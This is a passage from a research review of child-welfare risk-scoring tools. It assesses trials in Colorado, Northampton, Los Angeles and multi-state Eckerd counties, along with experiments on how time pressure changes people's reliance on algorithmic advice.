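Use of the tool rose over time, which rules out the simple explanation that teams stopped opening the score. But use could have risen whether workers were learning from the score or only opening it out of routine. The researchers had the model's score for every referral, including those that afternoon teams decided without seeing it. If workers were learning, afternoon decisions should have moved closer to the scores they hadn't seen, but Haim and Vaithianathan don't report such a test. They suggest that workers may have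 internalized the predictions, but elsewhere they call this unlikely because each worker saw few scores. A caseworker with four sessions a month, half of them in the morning, would see scores for at most eight referrals a month. Still, workers in Douglas County were guessing scores soon after they got their tool.

Haim and Vaithianathan also suggest that the model may have become less accurate after the pandemic changed who reports families and when. Researchers could check this by calculating the model's accuracy separately for each year, once enough time has passed to observe removals.

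A score could also become more influential as workers get used to it. *Routinized Deference* (2025) argues that workers under time pressure come to follow algorithmic recommendations by default and spend their effort on checking and exceptions. Using national records from 2010 to 2023, it finds that agencies that adopted screening algorithms did not investigate more often, but confirmed maltreatment in a substantially smaller share of cases. A fall in that share is only indirect evidence of deference, though, because it doesn't show what workers did when they saw a score.

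An agency's next step should depend on why the effect faded. Haim and Vaithianathan suggest that teams screen in high-risk referrals by default unless they give reasons not to. That could help if workers have started ignoring a useful score. But if they have already learned what they can from it, the rule would mostly add pressure to investigate families they have good reason to leave alone.

### Separate counties, related tools

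Readers could easily mistake this study and Grimon and Mills's trial for two analyses of the same events. Their tools use the same kind of model with about the same accuracy, both models were trained on statewide records from 2010 to 2014, and the study periods overlap. Haim and Vaithianathan don't name their state, but the two tracks in their county have the same names as those in CO4Kids' *How Colorado Responds to Child Abuse and Neglect Reports*.

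The trial county and Haim and Vaithianathan's county are almost certainly different. Theirs screened in 42% of children, and its records identified 17% as Black. The figures in the trial county were 30% and 3.6%, and its teams met only in the morning. The dates are stronger evidence. No team in Haim and Vaithianathan's county had the score before December 2021, more than a year after the trial began showing scores to teams. Medical Xpress (2022) reported that Larimer County was testing a tool modeled on Allegheny's, which would fit the trial. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services lists only two other Colorado counties with such tools, Arapahoe and Douglas. Douglas introduced its tool in 2019, which would leave Arapahoe as Haim and Vaithianathan's county. Neither paper names its county, so these identifications are inferences.

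The two studies therefore provide separate evidence about different families and workers, but their tools were not designed independently. Vaithianathan, of the Centre for Social Data Analytics, led the team that developed the tool in the trial county. A weakness in the shared approach, such as using removal as the target, would affect both studies.

Vaithianathan also has a professional stake in whether such tools work. Rittenhouse and colleagues disclosed her contract with Allegheny County, but the January 2026 draft of this study has no comparable statement. The study does have some protection against bias. Software determined which sessions showed the score, the outcomes come from state records, and the lead author, Amit Haim, works at a different university. The draft also reports small effects and openly describes problems with the data. But it mentions no preregistered analysis plan,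 which would have been valuable because the results change with the choice of records and adjustments.

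## Scores given to supervisors once an investigation is open

After an agency opens an investigation, the caseworker visits the home, talks to the parents and children, and collects records. A supervisor oversees several caseworkers and can't study every file closely. The supervisor has to choose which files to read in full, which caseworkers need advice, and when to press for services or for a child's removal. A risk score can help the supervisor decide where to spend time.

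*Algorithmic Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact Among US Children* (Eiermann, 2024) cites an estimate that decisions during investigations account for 81% of the unwarranted racial disparity in foster care placements, and screening for 19%.

Under the weighting model, a supervisor should usually give a score more weight than the caseworker does. The caseworker has been inside the home, while the supervisor knows the family mainly from the caseworker's account and may not have read the old records behind the score. The score should matter most in the first days of an investigation, before visits have turned up much new information.

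### The Northampton County trial

Northampton County in eastern Pennsylvania receives about 8,000 hotline calls a year, according to the Centre for Social Data Analytics' *CSDA contracted to build decision aid tool for Northampton County, PA* (2021). Its tool shows a score from 1 to 20 on a dial and predicts whether a child will enter care outside the home within one year, rather than the two years used in Allegheny and Colorado. County officials put the chance of entering care at about 1% for children in the "very low" band and 38% for those in the "very high" band, according to LehighValleyNews.com's *New AI tool helps Northampton Co. determine which child abuse reports to investigate*.

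*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, by Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, reports a randomized trial of the tool covering 4,752 child referrals over 14 months. Supervisors with access to the score saw it alongside the standard case records. Access increased foster care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk and changed little for the others. It also reduced later referrals for maltreatment. The researchers found no evidence that the score widened racial disparities. The abstract does not give the size of these effects.

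The group at highest risk was probably small, so only a large effect would have been distinguishable from chance. Suppose a tenth of the referrals had the highest scores, supervisors could see the score for half of these, and 38% of the children would have entered care anyway. Chance alone could then easily produce a difference of up to 9 percentage points between the two halves.

The trial may also have moved supervisors' attention from one group to the other. For example, a supervisor might normally spend an hour on each of 20 high-risk families. If the supervisor sees scores for ten of them and spends 75 minutes on each of those, taking the extra time from the other ten, the other ten get 45 minutes each. The trial would then show a gap of 30 minutes, although the families with scores gained only 15 and the high-risk families as a whole gained nothing. This could happen if the county assigned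 scores by referral, but not if it assigned them by supervisor and supervisors worked separately.

The county has also used the score at screening to free supervisors' time for riskier families. A supervisor had to approve a screener's decision not to refer a report for investigation, but could do so without reading the file if the score was between 1 and 8. But when a low score reflects only a lack of records, this rule lets supervisors skip the second reading even though the score is least informative in those cases.

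### Fewer reports after more removals

Fewer later referrals would normally be a good sign, though re-referral is a weak measure of harm. The drop in Northampton is harder to interpret because the score also led to more removals, and a child in foster care no longer lives in the home that a teacher or neighbor might have reported.

In a hypothetical example, 200 of 1,000 high-risk children enter foster care when supervisors don't see the score, and 250 do when they see it. In both cases, 40% of the children who stay at home are reported again, compared with 5% of those in care. The score therefore reduces the number of children reported again from 330 to about 313, although no home has become safer. Some of the avoided reports would have concerned real abuse that the removals prevented, and others would have been unfounded. These numbers also leave out the harm that separation can do to a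 child.

If removals were the only cause of the fall in repeat reports, the share of children reported again could fall by no more than the share removed rose. In the example, removals rise by 5 percentage points and repeat reports fall by 1.75, so removals could account for the whole fall. If repeat reports had fallen by 8 points, something else, such as services that helped, would have to explain at least 3 of those points.

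Comparing only the children who stayed at home would be a mistake. If supervisors with the score remove more of the children in greatest danger, those left at home will be safer on average even if the score helped none of them.

The increase in services should raise new referrals, because a family receiving services has more professionals in the home, and many of them must report suspected abuse. If referrals still fell by clearly more than placements rose, that would be fairly good evidence of less harm. Hospital records, which Grimon and Mills used in Colorado, would be better evidence.

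Giving supervisors the score could also strengthen the feedback loop that the ACLU's auditors described, because a supervisor who sees a high score can seek placement, the outcome the model predicts. Allegheny limits this problem by hiding the score from investigators.

### An alert for supervisors in Los Angeles

Los Angeles County investigated reports about 86,000 children in 2021. Many of its caseworkers were new, and one supervisor said in 2020 that the supervisors were also "very, very young". A 2019 state audit found that supervisors often reviewed safety assessments long after caseworkers had acted on them, according to the trade publication GCN. The county therefore wanted supervisors to notice complicated investigations earlier.

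*Los Angeles County Risk Stratification Model* (Putnam-Hornstein, Vaithianathan and colleagues, 2022) describes a tool that the county introduced in its Belvedere, Lancaster and Santa Fe Springs offices in August 2021. The model runs overnight on open investigations and uses the family's history and the current allegation to estimate the chance that a child will enter foster care within two years. The software labels an investigation for "enhanced support" if the estimate is in the top 10% and the investigation includes a child aged ten or younger. Staff do not see a number, and other investigations get no label.

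The label appears in a report that supervisors already used, and everyone working on the investigation can see it. County leaders suggested responses but did not require any. For example, a supervisor could review all the records with the caseworker before the first visit, consult a senior manager at the start instead of the end, or bring in a community organization to help the family.

In records held back for testing, 57% of the children who would have been labeled entered foster care within two years, compared with 9% of the others. The labeled tenth included 41% of all children who entered care, whereas a random tenth of investigations would include 10%. The developers did not compare the model with supervisors' own choices, which are not random. In about a third of the cases where children entered care, the removal resulted from the current investigation, which left little time to prevent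 it.

Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues also checked the label against child deaths. Of 19 children who died by homicide after an investigation that included a child aged ten or younger, about half would have had the label before they died, compared with 10% of children who did not die. This suggests that the label reflects danger to children as well as the agency's habits, though 19 deaths are too few for a precise estimate. Such deaths are so rare that, by a rough calculation, the model would have labeled more than a thousand children for each victim it identified.

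Supervisors could also view a summary of the family's history for every open investigation, labeled or not. The summary covered 16 warning signs that staff had helped choose, which they often looked for in the old computer system but took a long time to find. It might help a hurried supervisor more than the label, because it shows what to ask about. The county introduced both together, so comparing results before and after the launch couldn't separate their effects.

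The county used low predictions too, but only after investigations had ended. Reviewers looked at a sample of closed investigations of Black children in which the predicted chance of foster care was under 5%, nobody had alleged physical or sexual abuse, and the investigator had not confirmed maltreatment or opened a case. They asked whether the hotline could safely have sent these families to a community service instead. Low predictions can help reviewers find visits that may have been needless, which a label for high-risk families can't do.

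In 2022 the county reported more referrals to community services, fewer repeat reports and fewer missed assessments, according to GCN. Safe and Stable Futures, a group that campaigns for such tools, makes similar claims in an undated handout that still describes the program as a pilot. The handout also reports no increase in foster care placements. If that is right, the fall in repeat reports is not ambiguous in the way the fall in Northampton is.

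But neither source explains what comparison supports these claims. The county did not choose the three offices at random, and considered which other pilot projects they were in. The launch also came as schools were returning to normal after the pandemic, which would have changed how often teachers reported families. The claims are therefore much weaker evidence than a randomized trial would provide.

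### A million investigations in 121 counties

Eiermann (2024), who also led the study of recorded meetings in Douglas County, examined 1,028,074 reports from 121 counties in eight states. These counties used a predictive model during investigations but not at screening. In 116 of them, the model was Eckerd Rapid Safety Feedback, which estimates the chance that an agency will confirm maltreatment again within a year. When the estimate is above 50%, the caseworker usually reviews the evidence in depth and a supervisor reads the file independently.

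The main outcome is whether investigators confirmed maltreatment, a finding that can lead to services or to the child's removal from home. Eiermann compared investigations in the year after each county adopted its tool with similar ones in the year before. Matched children were close in age and shared the same county, race, gender, type of allegation and history of confirmed maltreatment. Eiermann then used a regression to adjust for trends over time and for changes in poverty, funding and the number of children investigated.

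Confirmations fell by 0.8 percentage points, or about 4% of the usual rate. The table shows this estimate with two checks. The first leaves out the two months on either side of the adoption date, in case agencies started slowly. The second is a placebo check that uses a date one year before each county adopted its tool, so any change at that date must have another cause.

| Change in confirmations, percentage points | Main estimate | Without the months around adoption | Placebo date |
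|---|---|---|---|
| All children | −0.8 | −0.8 | +0.2 |
| White children | −0.5 | +1.0 | −0.3 |
| Black children | −0.8 | 0.0 | +0.5 |
| Hispanic children | −1.2 | −1.2 | +1.3 |

Eiermann concludes that the tools reduced confirmations among Black and Hispanic children, while the change for white children was not statistically significant. But the estimates for Black and white children differ by only 0.3 points, which could easily be due to chance. The fall for Black children also disappears in the first check. The fall for Hispanic children remains in that check, but their rate had risen by about as much at the placebo date, so part of the later fall could be a return to normal. The table shows only weak evidence that the tools narrowed racial gaps and no sign that they widened them.

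Confirmations moved in the opposite direction among the children at highest risk. Eiermann could not obtain the tools' scores, so he built a substitute from each child's age, gender and history. Confirmations rose by 2.1 percentage points in the top tenth and fell by 1.3 points in the second-lowest tenth. They changed by 0.7 points or less in the other eight groups. The rise in the top tenth is compatible with the earlier result, because a group's average can fall while the rate rises among its highest-risk members.

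The contrast between high-risk and low-risk children is more believable than the size of any single change. The changes in ten equal groups should average out to roughly the overall change, but these average to a rise of about 0.3 points, while the overall change was a fall of 0.8. Eiermann matched each tenth separately, which could explain some of the difference but probably not all of it.

The finding about income is less direct than the one about race. Children in the top tenth were 1.4 times as likely as the average investigated child to come from a family on public assistance, such as food stamps or Medicaid. Eiermann infers from this that the tools increased confirmations among poor children generally. But at 1.4 times the average rate, the top tenth contains only 14% of the investigated children on assistance. The other 86% are in groups where confirmations changed much less and sometimes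 fell. Estimating the change separately for families with and without assistance would have been a better test.

The results also don't show whether decisions improved. Fewer confirmations could mean fewer wrong findings against parents or more missed abuse. More confirmations among high-risk children could mean that the extra review uncovered real maltreatment, or that caseworkers read ambiguous evidence more harshly once they knew the child was high-risk.

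The share of children with another confirmation of maltreatment within a year rose by 1.3 percentage points after adoption, but it rose by the same amount at the placebo date, so the study provides no evidence that the tools prevented repeated maltreatment and no good evidence that they caused it. Eiermann notes that since late 2018, more places have stopped using such tools than have started, commonly citing their limited long-term benefits.

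Eiermann used the share of a county's children under investigation as a measure of workload and found no clear relation between it and the effect on confirmations. This measure is crude because a county that investigates many children may also employ many caseworkers, so the result can't show whether hurried supervisors gained more from the scores.

### A high score and a close call

A score can direct a supervisor's attention to a family without making a difficult decision easier. Eiermann distinguishes two ways a tool might work during an investigation. It might prompt a closer look at borderline cases where the evidence is thin or conflicting, which should reduce both missed abuse and wrong findings. Or it might reveal high-risk families whom staff had not recognized, which should reduce missed abuse but could lead to more wrong findings.

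The value of a closer look depends on how likely it is to change the decision and how much that change would help. The table gives an invented example for a supervisor who has time to review one file carefully. Benefits are in arbitrary units.

| | Score | Caseworker's plan | Chance that a review changes the plan | Benefit if it does | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family A | 19 | Ask a court to remove the child | 2% | 100 | 2 |
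| Family B | 19 | Close the investigation | 15% | 100 | 15 |
| Family C | 10 | Undecided | 40% | 25 | 10 |
| Family D | 3 | Close the investigation | 1% | 25 | 0.25 |

A supervisor who sees only the scores can't tell A from B. Picking one of them at random gives an expected benefit of 8.5, which is less than the 10 from reviewing C, the borderline case with a mid-range score. A supervisor who also knows the caseworkers' plans would choose B. The caseworker there may feel quite sure of the plan, but a review is valuable because the plan conflicts with a high score and a mistake would be serious.

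In Northampton, placements and services rose mainly for the children at highest predicted risk, which fits the idea that supervisors gave high-scoring families more attention. At screening in Grimon and Mills's trial, by contrast, teams with the score did not investigate more high-scoring children. Supervisors may have responded more than screening teams because they had read less of the file, or because they could offer services without choosing between a full investigation and nothing.

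As with Allegheny's screeners, recording supervisors' plans and confidence before they see the score would show whether the score also decides the cases they are unsure about. An agency could use similar records from caseworkers to decide which files need a second reading. It could send a supervisor the files of high-scoring families whose caseworkers plan to close the investigation, and of any family whose caseworker is undecided, whatever the score.

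## Experiments on hurried decisions

None of the county studies varied how much time workers had, so they can't show how hurry changes the value of a risk score. Laboratory researchers can randomly assign time limits to participants. They can also choose tasks with known answers, so they can tell good advice from bad. But most of their participants are laypeople doing short tasks.

People who decide in a hurry have seen less of the evidence, so they could gain more from advice but also be less likely to notice when it is wrong.

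### How well people do with an algorithm in general

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled over 300 comparisons from more than 100 experimental studies. They expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two groups' average performance divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (an assistance gain, g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (no complementarity, g = −0.23, 95% interval −0.39 to −0.07). The combination did better than people alone when people were more accurate than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate.

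Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone have since built a system of AI agents that finds and reads new experiments (*AutoAnalysis*, 2026). Its October 2026 run covered 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35). The second figure rests on only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few researchers test the AI by itself. The update covers only generative AI, not simple predictive models, so the 2024 analysis is more relevant to risk scores. Both analyses pick the better of people alone and AI alone after seeing the results, which overstates how good it is because the higher score tends to be partly due to luck. Results also vary too much between experiments for either average to predict what will happen in a particular office.

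In the update, people improved more on their unaided performance when the AI was stronger than they were. This is compatible with the losses in the 2024 analysis, because a weaker partner gains a lot from a stronger one but also overrules some of its correct answers.

Hurry makes people less accurate but usually doesn't affect the algorithm's accuracy, so hurried people should gain more from the algorithm's advice and be less likely to outperform it.

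### Treating aliens against the clock

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) asked 316 people online to prescribe medicines to sick aliens. For each alien, participants read a list of symptoms and a set of rules, then chose one medicine. The best medicine scored 1, a second-best one 0.5 and a wrong one 0. An AI adviser gave a short reason for each recommendation, and its recommendations averaged 0.70.

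Half the participants saw a 60-second countdown for each alien, though they could keep working after it ran out. Some got no advice, some saw advice along with the puzzle, and some had to answer first, then saw the advice and could change their answer. Another group got a random mix of the three.

| | Score, no timer | Score, timer | Seconds per alien, no timer | Seconds per alien, timer | Matched poor advice, no timer | Matched poor advice, timer |
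|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 0.66 | 0.51 | 86 | 44 | | |
| Advice first | 0.77 | 0.74 | 76 | 41 | 41% | 59% |
| Own answer first | 0.79 | 0.76 | 79 | 55 | 36% | 44% |

Seeing the advice first raised the average score by 0.11 without a timer and by about twice as much, 0.23, with one. It also made up for most of the drop in scores caused by the timer. But each no-advice group had only about 20 people, and the difference between the two gains has a standard error of about 0.07, so it could be due to chance. In an earlier experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, 159 people alternated between timed and untimed rounds. The timer barely changed their scores without advice, and advice helped no more with the timer than without it. However, people who had worked with the timer tended to keep hurrying after it was gone, which made the timed and untimed rounds harder to compare.

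The last two columns show how often participants gave the same answer as the adviser when it recommended a wrong or second-best medicine. When the advice came first, the timer raised this rate from 41% to 59%. Hurried people probably choose a second-best medicine more often even without advice, so some of that rise may not be due to misplaced trust.

Hurried participants with advice scored higher than both hurried participants without it (0.51) and the adviser alone (0.70). This is complementarity, which hurry should have made less likely. One reason may be that participants could quickly check the adviser's reasoning against the rules on their screen. The improvement over the adviser alone was significant for the half of participants who least often matched poor advice, but mostly not for the other half. Participants' behavior in the first ten minutes predicted which half they would be in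 during the last ten.

### Pathologists with ten seconds

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, tested 28 pathology professionals, more than half of whom had over 15 years' experience. The participants estimated the percentage of tumor cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. They had a ten-second countdown for half of the images. The AI, a working system, was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

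Working alone, the professionals were off by an average of 13.6 percentage points without the countdown and 15.3 with it. With the AI, they were off by 11.7 and 12.2 points, respectively. The AI reduced the error by 1.8 points when they had time and 3.1 points when they were hurried. This is the same pattern as in the alien experiment, but the difference between the two gains could easily be due to chance (p = 0.46).

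The weight they gave the AI's estimate rose from 0.41 to 0.48 under the countdown. Rosbach and colleagues interpret this as a stronger bias towards the AI, but in the weighting model, people should rely more on advice when their own estimates get worse. If errors are independent and 0.41 was the right weight without the countdown, then

σw²/σs² = 0.41/0.59 = 0.69.

The unaided error grew by a factor of 1.13 (15.3/13.6), which raises this ratio to about 0.88 and the best weight to 0.47. By this rough calculation, the professionals increased their reliance by about as much as they should have. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), which appears to analyze the same 560 assisted judgments, reports that the professionals' confidence was nearly the same without the countdown (3.65 on a five-point scale) as with it (3.63).

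Advice did mislead them in some cases. Rosbach and colleagues checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of 25%, the share of tumor cells needed for one kind of DNA test. In 38 of the 560 judgments, a professional who had been on the correct side without advice ended up on the wrong side with the AI. Nineteen of these cases occurred under the countdown and 19 without it. The errors were larger under the countdown (27.8 points against 19.4), but with so few cases, the difference could be due to chance.

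The professionals moved from the wrong side of the line to the right one in only 29 judgments where the AI's estimate was correct. Their estimates therefore became more accurate on average, while their yes-or-no classifications may have become slightly worse. The difference between 38 and 29 is small, and some estimates would have crossed the line anyway, because people rarely give the same estimate twice. Still, screening is also a yes-or-no decision, so a score could improve workers' estimates of risk without improving their choices about whom to investigate.

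More experienced professionals relied less on the AI. Each step up a four-step experience scale lowered the measure of reliance by about 0.06, the same amount that the countdown raised it.

### Less time to look and less time to think

In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) asked 129 laypeople whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. The photographs disappeared after two, five or ten seconds. Participants then answered, saw a facial recognition system's answer, and could change their own. They knew the system was right 92.3% of the time.

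When participants had ten seconds to look, the system's advice raised their accuracy from about 68% to 80%. When they had two seconds, it raised their accuracy from about 63% to 78%. The gain was larger for the most hurried participants, and this difference was statistically significant. An earlier experiment with an easier set of faces showed a similar pattern, but the difference was not significant. In every condition, people with the system did much worse than the system would have done alone.

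Participants were most likely to switch to the system's answer after saying they were guessing, as expected from the weighting model. But they were poor at telling good advice from bad. By a rough calculation from the published figures, they gave up about half of their wrong answers when the system correctly disagreed, and about 40% of their right answers when it was mistaken. When the system was wrong, its advice reduced the number of correct answers by 44% after a two-second look and by 31% after a ten-second look. The system made only two errors at each time limit, too few to tell whether hurry made people accept more of them.

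Participants in that experiment had little time to look but unlimited time to consider the advice. Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, varied the time for each phase. The effect of shortening the first look depended on the task. Participants were more likely to follow the AI when they had more time to make their final decision.

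Hurry doesn't always make people follow advice. A worker who hasn't had time to read the file may rely on the score, but one who has already decided and has only a moment to reconsider may ignore it. This may partly explain why Douglas County's teams, who looked at the score last, changed so few decisions.

Other experiments give more reason to worry that hurried people will miss a system's mistakes. In Tatasciore and Loft's *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, participants accepted or rejected automated advice about which uncrewed vehicle to send on a mission. They noticed fewer of the system's errors when they had 12 seconds than when they had 25, according to *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025).

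Salatino and colleagues tested 36 military cadets and officers, who had 4 or 15 seconds to decide whether to launch simulated drone strikes. They found no clear effect of time pressure or AI advice on how often participants attacked. But participants felt slightly less responsible for their decisions when they had AI advice (69 versus 75 on a scale from −100 to 100) and when they had less time (71 versus 73).

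### When bad advice outweighs good

An invented example shows when hurry makes advice harmful. Without advice, a worker with enough time decides 80% of referrals correctly. She accepts half of the advice that correctly contradicts her and a tenth of the advice that wrongly contradicts her. When she is hurried, she decides 60% correctly without advice and can't tell good advice from bad, so she accepts three quarters of all advice that contradicts her. Her errors and the advice's errors are independent.

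Suppose the advice is right only half the time. In 1,000 hurried referrals, the screener would be wrong in 400 without advice. The advice is right in 200 of these, and she corrects 150 of those mistakes. She would be right in the other 600, but the advice is wrong in 300 of them, and she abandons 225 good decisions. Overall, she makes 75 fewer correct decisions with the advice than without it.

| How often the advice is right | Change in correct decisions per 1,000, with time | Change in correct decisions per 1,000, hurried |
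|---|---|---|
| 80% | +64 | +150 |
| 70% | +46 | +75 |
| 65% | +37 | +38 |
| 60% | +28 | 0 |
| 50% | +10 | −75 |

If the advice is right more than about 65% of the time, it helps her more when she is hurried. Below 60%, it makes her hurried decisions worse. The break-even point is 60% because that is how often she is right alone when hurried. In general, if someone accepts good and bad advice at the same rate r, the change in their accuracy is

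r × (accuracy of the advice − accuracy of the person alone).

Someone who can't check advice therefore benefits from it only if it is more accurate than they are. The worker in the example benefits even from advice that is right half the time if they have enough time to check it.

In the alien and face-matching experiments, the advice was much more accurate than hurried people were, so it isn't surprising that it helped them. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* (2021), by contrast, participants were already right 88.3% of the time without an automated aid, and 86.3% with it. They were also less accurate under high time pressure (83.7%) than under low (90.4%).

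A risk score's accuracy also varies between referrals. It may be more accurate than a hurried worker when a family has a long record that nobody has had time to read, but less accurate when the family has no record. A hurried worker who accepts every score may therefore make worse decisions on some referrals than they would without a score, even if the score helps on average.

Good advice doesn't fully make up for a lack of time either. With advice that is right in 80% of cases, the worker in the example makes 750 correct decisions out of 1,000 when hurried and 864 when she has enough time.

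### Before, after or on request

An agency could ask workers to decide before they see the risk score, so that they don't just adopt it. In the alien experiment, hurried people who answered first matched poor advice 44% of the time, down from 59%, but they took 14 seconds longer per alien, an increase of about a third. Participants' average score was almost the same either way, so answering first may have led them to reject some good advice as well as some bad.

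Whether answering first helps may depend on the person and the difficulty of the case. Swaroop and colleagues separately analyzed the group who got a random mix of conditions under time pressure. On hard puzzles, participants who tended to match poor advice scored 55% when they saw the advice first and 70% when they answered first. For the other participants, answering first took longer without clearly improving their scores. This was an exploratory analysis of part of the sample, so it needs replication.

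Another option is to show advice only when someone asks for it. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, with no time limit and an AI that was right 92.5% of the time. When 80 laypeople could choose whether to see the AI's answer, they asked for it in 27% of cases and were about as accurate overall as when they always saw it. They tended to follow advice they had asked for, even when it was wrong. When they didn't ask, they avoided some of the AI's mistakes but missed some of its correct answers.

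Kokje and colleagues also tested a version in which 86 people saw the AI's answer only if it contradicted their first decision. Participants were right 93.2% of the time, which was not significantly different from their accuracy when they saw the advice from the start. They accepted wrong advice in 0.9% of all decisions, compared with 2.1% when they always saw it. But in another 1.9% of decisions, the participant and the AI made the same mistake, so no advice appeared.

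In screening, this design would spare workers from reading scores that agree with them. Teams in Douglas County never questioned such scores. However, workers would soon learn that a missing score means agreement, and might find that as reassuring as seeing a score that agrees. The county would also have to decide which scores contradict a decision, since some, such as 12, don't clearly favor either choice.

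Relying on hurried workers to request advice could work poorly, because asking takes time and they must first notice that they need it. Kokje and colleagues' participants had no deadline, so their results can't show whether people under pressure would ask more or less often. The two Colorado trials can't show which timing is best either, because neither varied it at random.

### From a countdown to a hotline

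Pathologists also relied modestly more on advice when hurried, which suggests that lay experiments have some relevance to trained staff. Lay experiments may understate the benefit of advice, because Vaccaro and colleagues found that online crowdworkers gained less from AI than other participants did. But their update covers generative AI, and the crowdworkers may also have done different tasks from the other participants.

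The tasks are probably a bigger obstacle to applying these experiments to screening than the participants are. A screener with ten minutes instead of thirty can still read part of the file and choose which records to open. Time pressure in an office usually comes from the number of cases, as Rosbach and colleagues point out about pathology. Workers can therefore spend less time on easy cases and more on hard ones, which an experiment prevents when it sets a countdown on each image or puzzle.

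Workers may also be able to check a score in ways that participants could not. Participants in Hua and colleagues' study couldn't look at the faces again after seeing the system's answer, but Allegheny's screeners could go back to the original records if they had time.

The alien adviser and the facial recognition system also answered the same question as the participants, using the same evidence. But most risk scores leave out the current allegation and predict removal rather than whether a visit would help, so screeners can add more to the advice than the participants could.

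The effect sizes in these experiments therefore can't be applied directly to screening. A county could measure the effects in screening by randomly giving teams two or four referrals to review in a one-hour meeting, and randomly showing or hiding the score for each family. If the score matters more to hurried workers, its effect on decisions should be larger in the meetings with four referrals. To find out whether those decisions were also better, the county would need to track the children's later health, as Grimon and Mills did.
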